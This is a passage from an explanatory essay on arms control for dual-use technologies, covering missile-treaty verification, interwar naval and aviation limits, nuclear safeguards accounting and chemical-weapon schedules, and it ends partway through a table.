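# Arms control for dual-use technologies that are not inherently weapons

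## How a verified weapons limit works, and what it assumes

In arms control, states agree to restrict their own weapons. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, define it broadly as agreements on the research, development, production, fielding or use of weapons, particular weapon features or delivery vehicles. An agreement may ban a weapon outright, as the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions do. It may also cap the number each side holds, keep the underlying know-how from spreading, or restrict only how armed forces use the weapon in war. *The Purposes of Arms Control* sorts governments' reasons for wanting such agreements into disarmament for its own sake, stability (fewer weapons that reward whoever strikes first) and advantage over a rival, and finds that successful treaties have usually served several of these purposes at once.

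Verification is how each party to an agreement judges whether the others are keeping it. Under the American–Soviet treaties of the 1970s, each side relied on its own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which diplomats call national technical means. Later treaties added on-site inspections.

The best-known of these treaties cover objects that are plainly weapons. Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses, such as a drone that can photograph roofs or drop a grenade. Some dual-use technology, such as computing, is also general-purpose technology, meaning that much of the economy runs on it and weapons are a small part of its use. Treaties that count missiles are a poor model for controlling dual-use technology. The easiest way to see why is to follow a missile treaty from its first definition to its last inspection.

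### A stockpile limit, step by step

A stockpile limit is an agreement to cap or reduce the number of weapons of a defined type that a state may hold. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, set the cap at zero for land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains that the ban applied to both nuclear and conventionally armed missiles, but not to missiles on ships or aircraft.

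The negotiators began with definitions. The treaty text, reproduced in the US State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, defines a ballistic missile by its flight path and a new type's range as the greatest distance to which its owner has tested it. It then lists the existing types by name, including the American Pershing II and the Soviet SS-20. If a side stored a missile in separate stages, the longest stage counted as a whole missile. For certain types, a launch canister also counted as a missile unless its owner could prove that it did not contain such a missile.

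Next, each side declared how many missiles it had and where they were. As of 1 November 1987, the United States declared 689 intermediate-range and 170 shorter-range missiles, and the Soviet Union declared 826 and 926. The entry for Greenham Common, an air base in England, gives its latitude and longitude to the second and lists 101 cruise missiles and 29 launchers. The parties updated these data every six months. Between updates, a missile could be only in a declared deployment area, at a declared facility, or in transit between them for no more than 25 days. This rule was important because anyone who found an SS-20 anywhere else had found a violation, regardless of the total number of missiles.

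Inspectors then checked the declarations on site, within 90 days of the treaty's entry into force on 1 June 1988. Each side destroyed its missiles while the other side's inspectors watched. The Soviets destroyed the last of their 654 SS-20s in May 1991, and the cover of Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, an official history, shows the American and Soviet team chiefs signing the report together. The *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* summary on atomicarchive.com gives the final tally as 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles. This is slightly more than the total in the first declarations, partly because both sides also had to destroy types they had tested but never deployed.

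Monitoring continued after the missiles were destroyed. Each side could make 185 short-notice inspections over 13 years, with 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk was harder to monitor because it still built a permitted missile, one stage of which looked from the outside like a stage of a banned one. The United States therefore posted inspectors permanently at the factory's gates, while Soviet inspectors watched a former rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah. The parties also promised not to obstruct each other's satellites. For up to three years, either could ask the other to open the shelter roofs at a base for longer-range mobile missiles and display the missiles within six hours.

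New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, used the same method for a cap above zero. Each side could have 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) describes how the checking worked. Every missile had an identifier, usually its factory serial number, in a shared database, and each side notified the other when a missile moved between facilities. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. When inspectors arrived at a missile base, the hosts told them how many warheads were on each missile there. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

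Inspecting only one missile per visit can still expose cheating, because the missile is chosen at random. Suppose, for illustration, that one missile in ten carried an undeclared extra warhead. Ten random picks in a year would find at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, and a country that kept cheating would face the same odds the next year.

A side also had to leave visible traces when it removed a launcher from the count. It could fill a missile silo with gravel. It could cut the launching gear off a missile truck and, if it wanted to keep the truck for other work, repaint the surfaces visible to satellites.

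The parties had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications by February 2023, when Russia suspended its participation. They had halted inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2023 that without inspectors on site the United States could no longer precisely verify the number of deployed Russian warheads, although the State Department thought it was probably under 1,550 at the end of 2022. Satellites can find silos and submarines but cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone.

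Neither treaty is in force today. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, alleging Russian violations. New START expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, Russia had offered in September 2025 to observe the main limits for another year, and the United States did not respond. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) notes that the expiry left the two countries without a bilateral limit on strategic weapons for the first time in decades. Talks on a successor had still not begun in late September 2026, when the Kremlin complained about the delay, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026).

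### What the procedure takes for granted

Political disputes and alleged cheating ended these treaties. Counting the missiles had been feasible throughout, largely because of the characteristics of the missiles themselves.

Inspectors can recognise long-range missiles. The missiles number in the hundreds, and each is large enough to carry a serial number, so the parties can count them. They are also slow to make. The Congressional Research Service put Russian production at fewer than ten new missiles a year, compared with dozens in the 1980s, and concluded that Russia would have little ability to build up a hidden reserve. Missiles have little civilian value, so destroying them costs the economy almost nothing. Inspectors who visit a missile base learn about missiles but not much about the host's civilian economy.

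These assumptions were already under some strain in the INF Treaty. The look-alike stage at Votkinsk posed a recognition problem, but permanently monitoring that one factory could solve it. Drones were a harder problem because a long-range armed drone fits the treaty's definition of a covered cruise missile rather well. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that stays up by aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and it counted land-based ones that delivered weapons. Schoernig and Sauer (2025), in *Emerging Disruptive Technologies*, recount that Russia wanted the treaty to cover such drones and that the United States insisted they were not missiles.

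These assumptions fail completely for smaller and cheaper machines. Farmers, surveyors and film crews buy the same quadcopters (small drones with four rotors) as soldiers do, and Schoernig and Sauer point out that many of the expendable attack drones in the war in Ukraine are repurposed commercial quadcopters. Arming one can be a matter of attaching a small charge or a release clip, so an honest declaration could become wrong within hours. A cap on all quadcopters would mostly affect people with no connection to any army, while enforcing a cap on only the armed ones would require somebody to find them.

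Robot dogs, which are four-legged walking robots, make it hard to say what the treaty should count. The US Marines tested a large legged machine, the Legged Squad Support System, to carry loads, so it was military equipment but not a weapon. A robot built to patrol a factory becomes a weapon when someone bolts a rifle to its back, and can return to patrolling when the rifle is removed. Makers still sell far fewer legged robots than drones, so for now inspection is a greater difficulty than numbers. To show that a plant was not preparing an armed version, its owner might have to let a rival country's engineers examine the motors and balance software, which are most of what the company has to sell.

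Inspectors cannot count copies of a navigation program, which plans a route and steers a vehicle along it, because copies cost almost nothing to make. Deleting one in front of an inspector proves only that one copy is gone. The same code can guide a parcel or a bomb, and an inspector who wants to know which has to read the code, which also reveals how every other product that uses it works.

Schoernig and Sauer conclude that counting weapons based on new technologies is "a futile exercise". That seems right for small drones and software, but it is too strong as a claim about everything in their field. The American Predator, which flew reconnaissance missions in the Balkans in the 1990s before it carried missiles, is a large aircraft with no consumer version, and a treaty could count Predators much as it counts bombers. Telling the armed ones from the unarmed ones would take closer inspection,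 but there would be far fewer of them to inspect than small drones.

### Why rare violations produce false alarms

A hypothetical example shows the effect of large numbers. A country has 1,000,000 drones, of which 10,000 are secretly armed. An inspection system checks every drone, detects half of the armed ones, and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones.

- Correct alarms: 50 percent of 10,000, or 5,000.
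- False alarms: 1 percent of 990,000, or 9,900.
- Share of alarms that are correct: 5,000 out of 14,900, or about 34 percent.

So about two in three alarms involve an innocent owner, even though the system wrongly flags only 1 percent of harmless drones. This happens because harmless drones outnumber armed ones by 99 to 1. If the inspectors spotted 90 percent of the armed drones, just under half of the alarms would be correct. Cutting the error rate on harmless drones to 0.1 percent instead would raise the share of correct alarms to about 83 percent, but the inspectors would still miss 5,000 armed drones, which may be enough for an attack.

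A missile such as the SS-20 has no civilian use, so finding one where it isn't allowed is evidence against the government that owns it. An armed drone found in a warehouse might belong to the army, a criminal or a hobbyist, and the inspecting state would have to investigate further before accusing anybody.

### Three concepts and four alternatives

Three concepts describe what has gone wrong here, and between 2019 and 2023 political scientists built a formal model and a dataset around them.

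Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. It depends on what the item looks like, how it is built, where it is kept, and how quickly a civilian item or plant can be converted to military use.

Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Wide use makes inspection more intrusive, because an inspector who comes to check one thing also sees many others.

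The transparency–security trade-off is the problem that monitoring thorough enough to reveal cheating may also expose secrets and so weaken the inspected state. An agreement needs a level of monitoring that satisfies the inspecting state and that the inspected state can accept, and for some technologies there may be no such level.

The covers placed over warheads during New START inspections were a simple answer to this trade-off, because inspectors only needed to count the warheads. Covers won't work for a navigation program, because inspectors would need to check the same lines of code that its owner needs to hide.

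Since a stockpile limit works badly for such technologies, governments and researchers have turned to other methods. One is to inspect civilian activity to check that it matches what its owner declares, as international inspectors do at nuclear power plants. Another is to control transfers. An export control legally requires a licence to send listed goods, software or know-how abroad, and governments apply it at the border, where they already check what passes. Export controls work better for objects than for ideas. *Modernizing Arms Control* (Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues, 2020) argues that controls on algorithms would be hard to enforce and suggests controlling AI chips, or the equipment that makes them, instead.

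States can also monitor the capabilities of a machine, factory or computing centre without first settling what it is for. Lamberth and Scharre mention limits on computing hardware and on features that an outsider can observe, such as a vehicle's size, weight or payload.

The remaining method is a rule on use, a norm or law about what people may do with a technology, whoever owns it. The ban on blinding lasers comes close to this. It forbids the use in war of lasers designed specifically to blind people permanently, whatever their power. Such a rule doesn't require counting equipment and leaves civilian owners alone, but violations may be discovered only after the harm is done. Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans have generally held better in the history of war than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others. This is a reason for caution, because a complete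 ban is not an option for a technology that farmers, factories and programmers use every day.

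## 1919 to 1939: limits on warships and the dispute over civil aircraft

Governments were already trying to control a dual-use technology, aircraft, between the world wars. In that period the great powers agreed to limit battleships, and the limits held down battleship building for more than a decade. They also talked for years about limiting military aircraft but reached no agreement. Battleships were easy to tell from merchant ships, but many officials believed that a mechanic could turn an airliner into a bomber.

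### Why battleships needed no inspectors

At the Washington conference, which ended in February 1922, five naval powers capped their capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that were then the main measure of naval strength. The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924) defines a capital ship as a warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaces more than 10,000 tons or carries a gun of more than 8 inches in calibre. New capital ships could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches, and with a few exceptions the powers could not start building any for ten years. The treaty names the 70 existing ships that the powers could keep for the time being.

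The United States, Britain and Japan extended the method to smaller warships in the 1930 London treaty. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* shows that France and Italy signed other parts of the treaty but not its tonnage caps. The table gives the caps in tons, counting each ship's weight with crew, weapons and stores aboard but without fuel.

| | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy |
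|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches (1930) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | none | none |
| Other cruisers (1930) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | none | none |
| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | none | none |
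| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | none | none |

The American, British and Japanese caps on capital ships are in the ratio 5:5:3, and the French and Italian caps are about 1.7 each on the same scale.

Neither treaty provided for inspections. The parties told each other when they laid down a ship and when they finished it, with its displacement and main dimensions, and otherwise relied on newspapers and spies. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes British, American and French officials who thought this was enough. Shipyards built battleships in the open and took years over each one, so rivals had time to notice an extra ship and respond. The British Admiralty wrote in 1932 that there could be "no real doubt as to the facts" about the number of ships or the size of their guns. It accepted that a rival might build a ship slightly over the weight limit without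 being caught, but did not think this mattered much.

Merchant ships did raise a small conversion problem, since navies had put guns on liners in earlier wars. One article of the Washington treaty barred any peacetime preparation for arming merchant ships except strengthening their decks for guns of up to 6 inches. A liner with 6-inch guns could hunt cargo ships, but it lacked an armour belt and heavy turrets, which no shipyard could add quickly. The London treaty used similar design features to decide which naval support ships were exempt from the caps. A troop transport lost its exemption if it had armour plate, torpedo tubes, a gun above 6.1 inches or a design speed above 20 knots.

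The Washington powers limited aircraft carriers but not aircraft. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials ruled out direct limits on aircraft because nobody could verify where the civilian aircraft industry ended and military use began. British officials remarked that limits would be easier if military aviation "developed on lines different from civil aviation". According to *Air Forces*, a news report of December 1921, the conference's aircraft experts also declined to recommend rules for using aeroplanes in war and left the matter to a wider conference.

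### German factories and aircraft after Versailles

In Germany, Allied inspectors tried to separate civilian from military industry. The Treaty of Versailles (1919) forbade Germany an air force and restricted its arms production, and the inspectors had about 7,000 factories to consider. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, draw on the historian Richard Shuster to describe the difficulty. The inspectors had orders to distinguish general machinery from machinery made specially for weapons, such as gun lathes, but many machines could be used for both civilian and military work. Germany argued that it needed its factories to earn the money for reparations. The firm Rheinmetall made artillery under cover of railway work.

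From 1922 to 1926, the Allies treated a German aeroplane as military if its speed, ceiling or load exceeded numerical limits. Such limits are fairly easy to apply, but a good airliner also needs speed and a large load, so the limits held back civil aviation too.

Coe and Vaynman report that Britain and France both thought the supervision of Germany had worked, and that the British worried about what they would miss as it wound down in the 1920s. The Rheinmetall case weakens that judgement a little. A bigger reason for caution is that Germany had lost a war and could not refuse supervision, and the Allies stood to gain if inspectors exposed its weaknesses. An undefeated power would have had to agree to the same supervision.

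### The airliner problem at Geneva

When the World Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva in February 1932, many people in Britain expected the next war to begin with a "knock-out blow", in which heavy bombing of cities would force a surrender within days or weeks. *World police for world peace* (Holman, 2009) traces the popularity of this idea to articles that P.R.C. Groves, a former British air adviser at Geneva, published in *The Times* in 1922. Groves also argued that if every country scrapped its bombers, a country with a large airline could still attack its neighbours with converted airliners, and Britain's airlines were weaker than those on the Continent.

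The bombing potential of civil aircraft mattered more the further disarmament went, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose two countries have 1,000 bombers each, and one also has 200 airliners that can each carry half a bomber's load. The airliners add 10 percent to that country's striking power. If both countries cut to 100 bombers, the airliners double its striking power. If both cut to zero, only the country with the airliners has a bombing force.

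The French delegation had the same worry. The League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (April 1932) argued that a civil aircraft only had to be fitted with weapons to become a military one, so countries would be afraid to limit their air forces while other countries' airlines were free to grow.

Delegates could not agree on which aircraft were dangerous. In May the conference's Air Commission resolved that all air weapons could serve offensive purposes to some extent. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Air Armaments* (1932) reported that the commission also rejected, by 22 votes to 7, a German motion to class all military aviation as offensive and therefore subject to abolition or international control. The German delegate pointed out that the Allies had abolished his country's air force on those grounds.

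In July the conference adopted a resolution that prohibited air attacks on civilians outright and promised to abolish all bombing between the parties. Before bombing could be abolished, as Spain's representative de Madariaga (1932) explained in *Report Submitted to the Bureau on the Question of Air Forces*, the powers had to agree on limits for military aircraft, public disclosure of information about civil ones, and an international regime for civil aircraft above a certain specification. He thought the rule protecting civilians would remain "purely theoretical" unless states also abolished bombing or confined it to military targets.

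### Plans to take aviation out of national hands

Under the French scheme, states would keep small civil aircraft, but regional bodies called International Air Transport Unions would own every transport aircraft above a certain empty weight. International companies would fly these aircraft with pilots from the member states. States would keep their airfields, and factories in those states would share the orders for new aircraft. The French delegation left the weight limit blank and admitted that the scheme might also need a limit on engine power.

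France wanted the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, to be able to requisition the whole fleet of airliners at any time, and wanted states to promise never to do so themselves. The airliners would be as easy to convert to military use as before, but only the League would be entitled to convert them.

British campaigners went further. In 1934 Philip Noel Baker, a scholar of international relations, proposed a League air police of about a thousand fighters, with bases in smaller countries such as Sweden. He estimated that it would cost no more than £20 million a year, a fifth of what Europe was spending on national air forces. He thought fighters would be enough because, once states had disbanded their air forces, the police would face only converted airliners, which he expected to be much worse aircraft.

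A committee whose secretary was the editor Jonathan Griffin wanted one corporation, World Airways, to own all aircraft and aerodromes. The public would buy its shares at post offices. The corporation could not insure its aircraft against war, so that shareholders would lose money even in wars that did not involve their country.

Holman finds support for such ideas well beyond the left. Labour promised an international air police in its 1935 manifesto, and the Liberals wanted controls on civil aviation. Winston Churchill became president of the British section of the New Commonwealth, a society that campaigned for an international police force. In the November 1932 speech in which he warned that "the bomber will always get through", Stanley Baldwin also spoke well of international control of civil aviation, though without much hope. The historian Waqar Zaidi argues in *Technological Internationalism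 and World Order* (2021) that the proposals reflected a national enthusiasm for flying and Britain's strength in aviation and science, as well as fear of bombing.

British critics objected mainly to the loss of national control. Harold Balfour, a Conservative MP, wanted Britain to stay free to develop civil aviation for its own needs. J.M. Spaight, a jurist at the Air Ministry, thought Europe would have to become a federation before it could have an international air force.

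In February 1933 the American delegate, Hugh Gibson, said that his country's geography made international control of civil aviation neither feasible nor desirable, according to the news report *Regulation of Aviation*. On 3 April, Argentina, Canada, Japan and the United States declared such control unacceptable outside Europe. The following year the British foreign secretary, John Simon, said he knew of no other government that had explicitly opposed the idea, according to Hansard (1934), the record of Parliament's debates.

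By then the talks had stopped. The Air Commission last met on 17 March 1933 (Hansard, 1936), and Germany, with Hitler now in power, left the conference that October. When an MP asked in June 1935 about reviving the air plan, Anthony Eden answered that pressing for more discussion would serve no useful purpose until governments had reached an understanding (Hansard, 1935).

### What inspectors might have found

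Britain and France disagreed about how to verify a limit on air forces. According to Coe and Vaynman, who draw on British cabinet papers, France would not accept limits on air or land forces without inspections because it wanted to be sure that Germany stayed weaker. Britain resisted inspections because it feared what they would show about its own forces.

The Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspectors might discover how far British stocks of war material had fallen. The First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the navy, spoke of "the bareness of the cupboard". In the Locarno treaty of 1925, Britain had guaranteed France against German attack, and a cabinet paper of 1933 argued that inspections would show the French that the guarantee was useless. American officials similarly feared what Japanese inspectors might learn about the defences of the Philippines.

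Coe and Vaynman conclude that British resistance to inspection caused the attempts at general disarmament to fail. The British papers are good evidence for the transparency–security trade-off, since ministers and officials had no obvious reason to invent such an embarrassing motive in private. They are weaker evidence about civil aircraft, because the secret was a shortage of military stores, which inspectors could have found just as easily while checking a limit on purely military equipment. Eden told Parliament that Britain had proposed several times that a permanent commission study the supervision of civil aviation (Hansard, 1935), so the government seems to have objected less to inspectors at its airports than at its military depots.

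### How much convertibility mattered

Convertibility was a real obstacle, because the delegates made the abolition of bombing depend on a regime for civil aircraft and never agreed on one. But political disputes would probably have defeated the air proposals anyway. Germany wanted equality with France, France wanted to stay ahead, and even a perfect method for telling airliners from bombers would not have settled that. Britain, which used aircraft to keep order in Iraq, proposed a ban on bombing in its draft convention of March 1933 but exempted bombing for "police purposes" in outlying regions. Even the naval limits, which had none of these technical problems, lapsed at the end of 1936 after Japan gave notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty.

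Because civil aircraft could be converted into bombers, the dispute involved more parties. Five naval powers could agree on the number of battleships among themselves, but a treaty on bombers also had to settle the future of airlines. That meant bargaining with Canada and Argentina, though neither was likely to bomb a European city, and with everyone at home who saw civil aviation as a matter of national pride or imperial business.

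In their dataset of weapons technologies, Vaynman and Volpe code military aircraft as distinguishable from civilian types. This fits later jet fighters and bombers better than it fits the aircraft of 1932. Germany's national airline carried passengers in the Junkers 52, and in 1936 Germany used the same type as a bomber in Spain. Engines were even harder to classify. Britain sold 80 Armstrong Siddeley aircraft engines to Germany in the mid-1930s. Time magazine reported that the French embassy suggested the engines might easily power bombers and got a curt reply.

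Noel Baker was probably right that a converted airliner would lose to a purpose-built fighter, but the airliner could still have reached a city with no fighters nearby. An inspector at an aerodrome in 1932 could usually have distinguished a bomber from an airliner, but could not have determined how many airliners a government could arm within a week.

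## 1946 to 2001: inspecting civilian industry instead of counting weapons

After 1945, nuclear technology raised the same problem as airliners that could be converted into bombers, but the potential weapon was far more destructive. A reactor that generates electricity also produces plutonium, and a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs. Counting finished bombs would have given governments almost no warning, so over the next half-century they tried to monitor the civilian industries that could produce weapons. This worked fairly well for nuclear material and less completely for chemicals. Governments never agreed on an inspection system for biology or satellites.

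### The 1946 plan for international ownership

In January 1946 a US government committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, how the world might control atomic energy. One of them was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, the consultants concluded unanimously that inspectors could not enforce a ban on atomic weapons if nations remained free to run their own atomic industries.

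The consultants' main reason was rivalry between nations. Peaceful and military work follow the same route for much of the way, so each country would suspect its rivals of preparing a bomb under cover of peaceful work, and that fear would tempt it to cheat. Inspection would also be hard in practice. Inspectors would have to follow the material through every stage from mine to weapon. A single gaseous diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need about 300 inspectors, who would check people as well as meters and keep track of scientists and probably students. The consultants doubted that talented people would want such a job. They also pointed out that inspectors can't search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of.

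The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. Nations would keep the less dangerous work, including most research. The advantage was as much legal as technical, because an inspector who found a nation mining uranium would not have to work out what the ore was for. The mine itself would be a violation, or what the report called a "red light". Under the later INF Treaty, an SS-20 missile found outside its declared area was likewise a violation in itself.

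All this depended on the fact that uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and that rich deposits of it occur in relatively few places. Barnard and colleagues wrote that control would be "vastly more difficult" if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. They also wanted to cover thorium, because a country that had obtained some uranium could use thorium to make more explosive material.

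The plan resembled the French scheme of 1932 for international airlines, and it also failed because governments disagreed over who would give up what. Acheson's committee noted that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to open its mines to outsiders while the Americans still had the only arsenal. In June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented an amended version to the United Nations that added penalties no great power could veto. The Soviet government rejected it and wanted the existing bombs destroyed first.

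### How nuclear safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments founded in 1957, took on the inspection job that the consultants had thought hopeless. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the IAEA check all their nuclear material. These checks are called safeguards. The countries may still own reactors, enrich uranium and separate plutonium, so having these capabilities is not by itself a warning sign.

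Inspections of civilian nuclear sites are intrusive, but they reveal little outside the nuclear industry. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would send inspectors to spy on the country's nuclear firms. They did not complain of wider military risks, since inspectors would learn little about an army from a power station. They also saw an advantage in showing Moscow that they were not secretly building a bomb.

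A state starts by describing each plant to the agency, including its layout and how material will move through it. For a new plant, it must do this before any nuclear material arrives. Inspectors compare the building with the description. The operator then keeps accounts of every receipt, shipment and loss, and regularly measures the material on hand. Inspectors audit the accounts and take their own measurements.

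The agency uses a "significant quantity" to decide how closely to inspect. This is roughly the amount of material from which somebody might be able to make one bomb, allowing for waste. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary gives these quantities and estimates of how long a prepared country would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts. The last column shows the agency's standard goals for how soon it should detect a diversion, from the glossary's 2001 edition.

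| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
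| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The detection goals roughly follow the conversion times, so that other governments hear of a diversion while they can still respond. The match is poorest for the material that can be converted fastest. A country that diverted plutonium metal could finish the weapon parts in ten days, so the agency could meet its one-month detection goal and still be too late. The agency may also apply longer goals in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity.

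Between visits, inspectors rely on seals and cameras. If a container's seal is broken or missing, inspectors know they need to measure the contents again, although the seal doesn't stop anyone from opening the container. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), in 2025 the agency checked more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications.

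The IAEA's workload is manageable because the nuclear industry is small. In 2024 its work covered just over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, according to the agency's figures. Allied inspectors in Germany after 1919 had about 7,000 factories to consider in that one country.

### A small material balance

In a reactor, operators handle fuel as separate items, and inspectors can count them. Nothing should be missing. A reprocessing plant, which dissolves used fuel to extract plutonium, handles liquids and powders, and some material always sticks to pipes or escapes accurate measurement. The agency calls the gap in the accounts "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

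MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the stock the operator measures at the end. The expression in brackets gives what the final stock should be.

Suppose a small plant starts the year with 20 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg and ships 390 kg. It should have 30 kg left. If the operator measures 24 kg, 6 kg is unaccounted for, which is three-quarters of a significant quantity.

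The gap could easily be measurement error. The IAEA's expected error for this kind of plant is 1 percent (one standard deviation), which is 4 kg if we apply it to the 400 kg that came in. If errors follow a bell curve, a plant that had diverted nothing would show a gap of 6 kg or more about one year in 15. The agency usually sets its tests so that such plants fail no more than 5 percent of the time. Here that means raising an alarm only if at least 6.6 kg is missing, so this plant passes.

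An operator who stole 8 kg would set off the alarm about 64 percent of the time. The agency's 2001 glossary treats 90 percent as a high probability of detection. At this plant, the accounts would reach that level only for thefts of about 12 kg or more.

The error grows with the amount of material a plant handles. If a plant handles 8,000 kg a year, the error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A theft of 8 kg would then set off the alarm about 6 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if nothing had been stolen, so the accounts would be nearly useless for detecting a theft of this size.

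If the accounts were closed every month, the monthly error would be about 6.7 kg, and the chance of detecting a sudden theft of 8 kg would rise to about a third. But with twelve tests a year, a plant with no missing plutonium would have a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm. This is why large plants also need cameras, seals and instruments that monitor the routes by which plutonium could leave.

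### Undeclared plants and absent inspectors

A material balance covers only material the IAEA knows about. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the agency regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material at the Tuwaitha research centre while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at the same site. The accounts for the declared material contained little evidence of the weapons programme.

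Between 1992 and 1997, the agency's governing board approved new measures in response. Inspectors could wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of nuclear material. In countries that accepted an additional agreement, they could also visit places outside the declared plants. These measures make secret work easier to detect, though inspectors still need some idea of where to look.

By mid-November 2026, the IAEA had been unable to verify Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium for 17 months because its inspectors could not visit. Before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, according to *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026). If all of it was at 60 percent, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, which is more than ten significant quantities. In July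 2025 the agency reminded Iran that its goal was to detect the diversion of even one such quantity within a month (IAEA, 2025).

An interim peace accord in June 2026 seemed to promise access, and the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said the first task would be to check whether the seals were intact. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power reactor in September. But in November, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reported that Iran refused to discuss resuming inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks. Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. It asked the agency to keep what it learned confidential, an understandable concern for a country that expects to be bombed.

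One of the sites is an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025. The inspectors were due to arrive on the day the bombing began. They had still never been inside when Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) described the agency as "increasingly concerned" about the plant.

The consultants of 1946 were too pessimistic about inspection in general. They expected rivalry between nations to destroy an inspection system from the outset, but one has operated for decades, and most countries with nuclear power have not built a bomb. Their warning about enrichment has held up better. Finding an Iranian enrichment plant would have been enough to prove a violation of their plan, but under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, governments have argued for more than 20 years about what Iran's plants are for.

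### Chemicals: a ban by purpose

Chemical weapons do not depend on a single material the way nuclear weapons depend on uranium. Chlorine, which armies used as a poison gas in 1915, also purifies drinking water, and a complete list of poisons would soon be out of date. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, therefore bans chemicals based on their intended purpose.

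Under this rule, the general-purpose criterion, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and keeps to types and quantities "consistent with such purposes". Chlorine is therefore legal in a tank at a waterworks but is a chemical weapon in a bomb. The ban also covers new poisons without an amendment.

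Inspectors cannot check the purpose of every chemical, so the convention also has three lists, called schedules, to focus inspections. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few civilian uses, Schedule 2 those with some commercial use, and Schedule 3 those that industry makes in large amounts. Plants must declare activity above certain yearly amounts, and larger plants must accept routine inspections.

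| Group | Example | Declare above | Routine inspections above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | 100 g in a research laboratory | All declared facilities |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 1 tonne (less for the most toxic) | 10 tonnes (less for the most toxic) |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics and once a war gas | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
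| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | 200 tonnes (30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine) | 200 tonnes |

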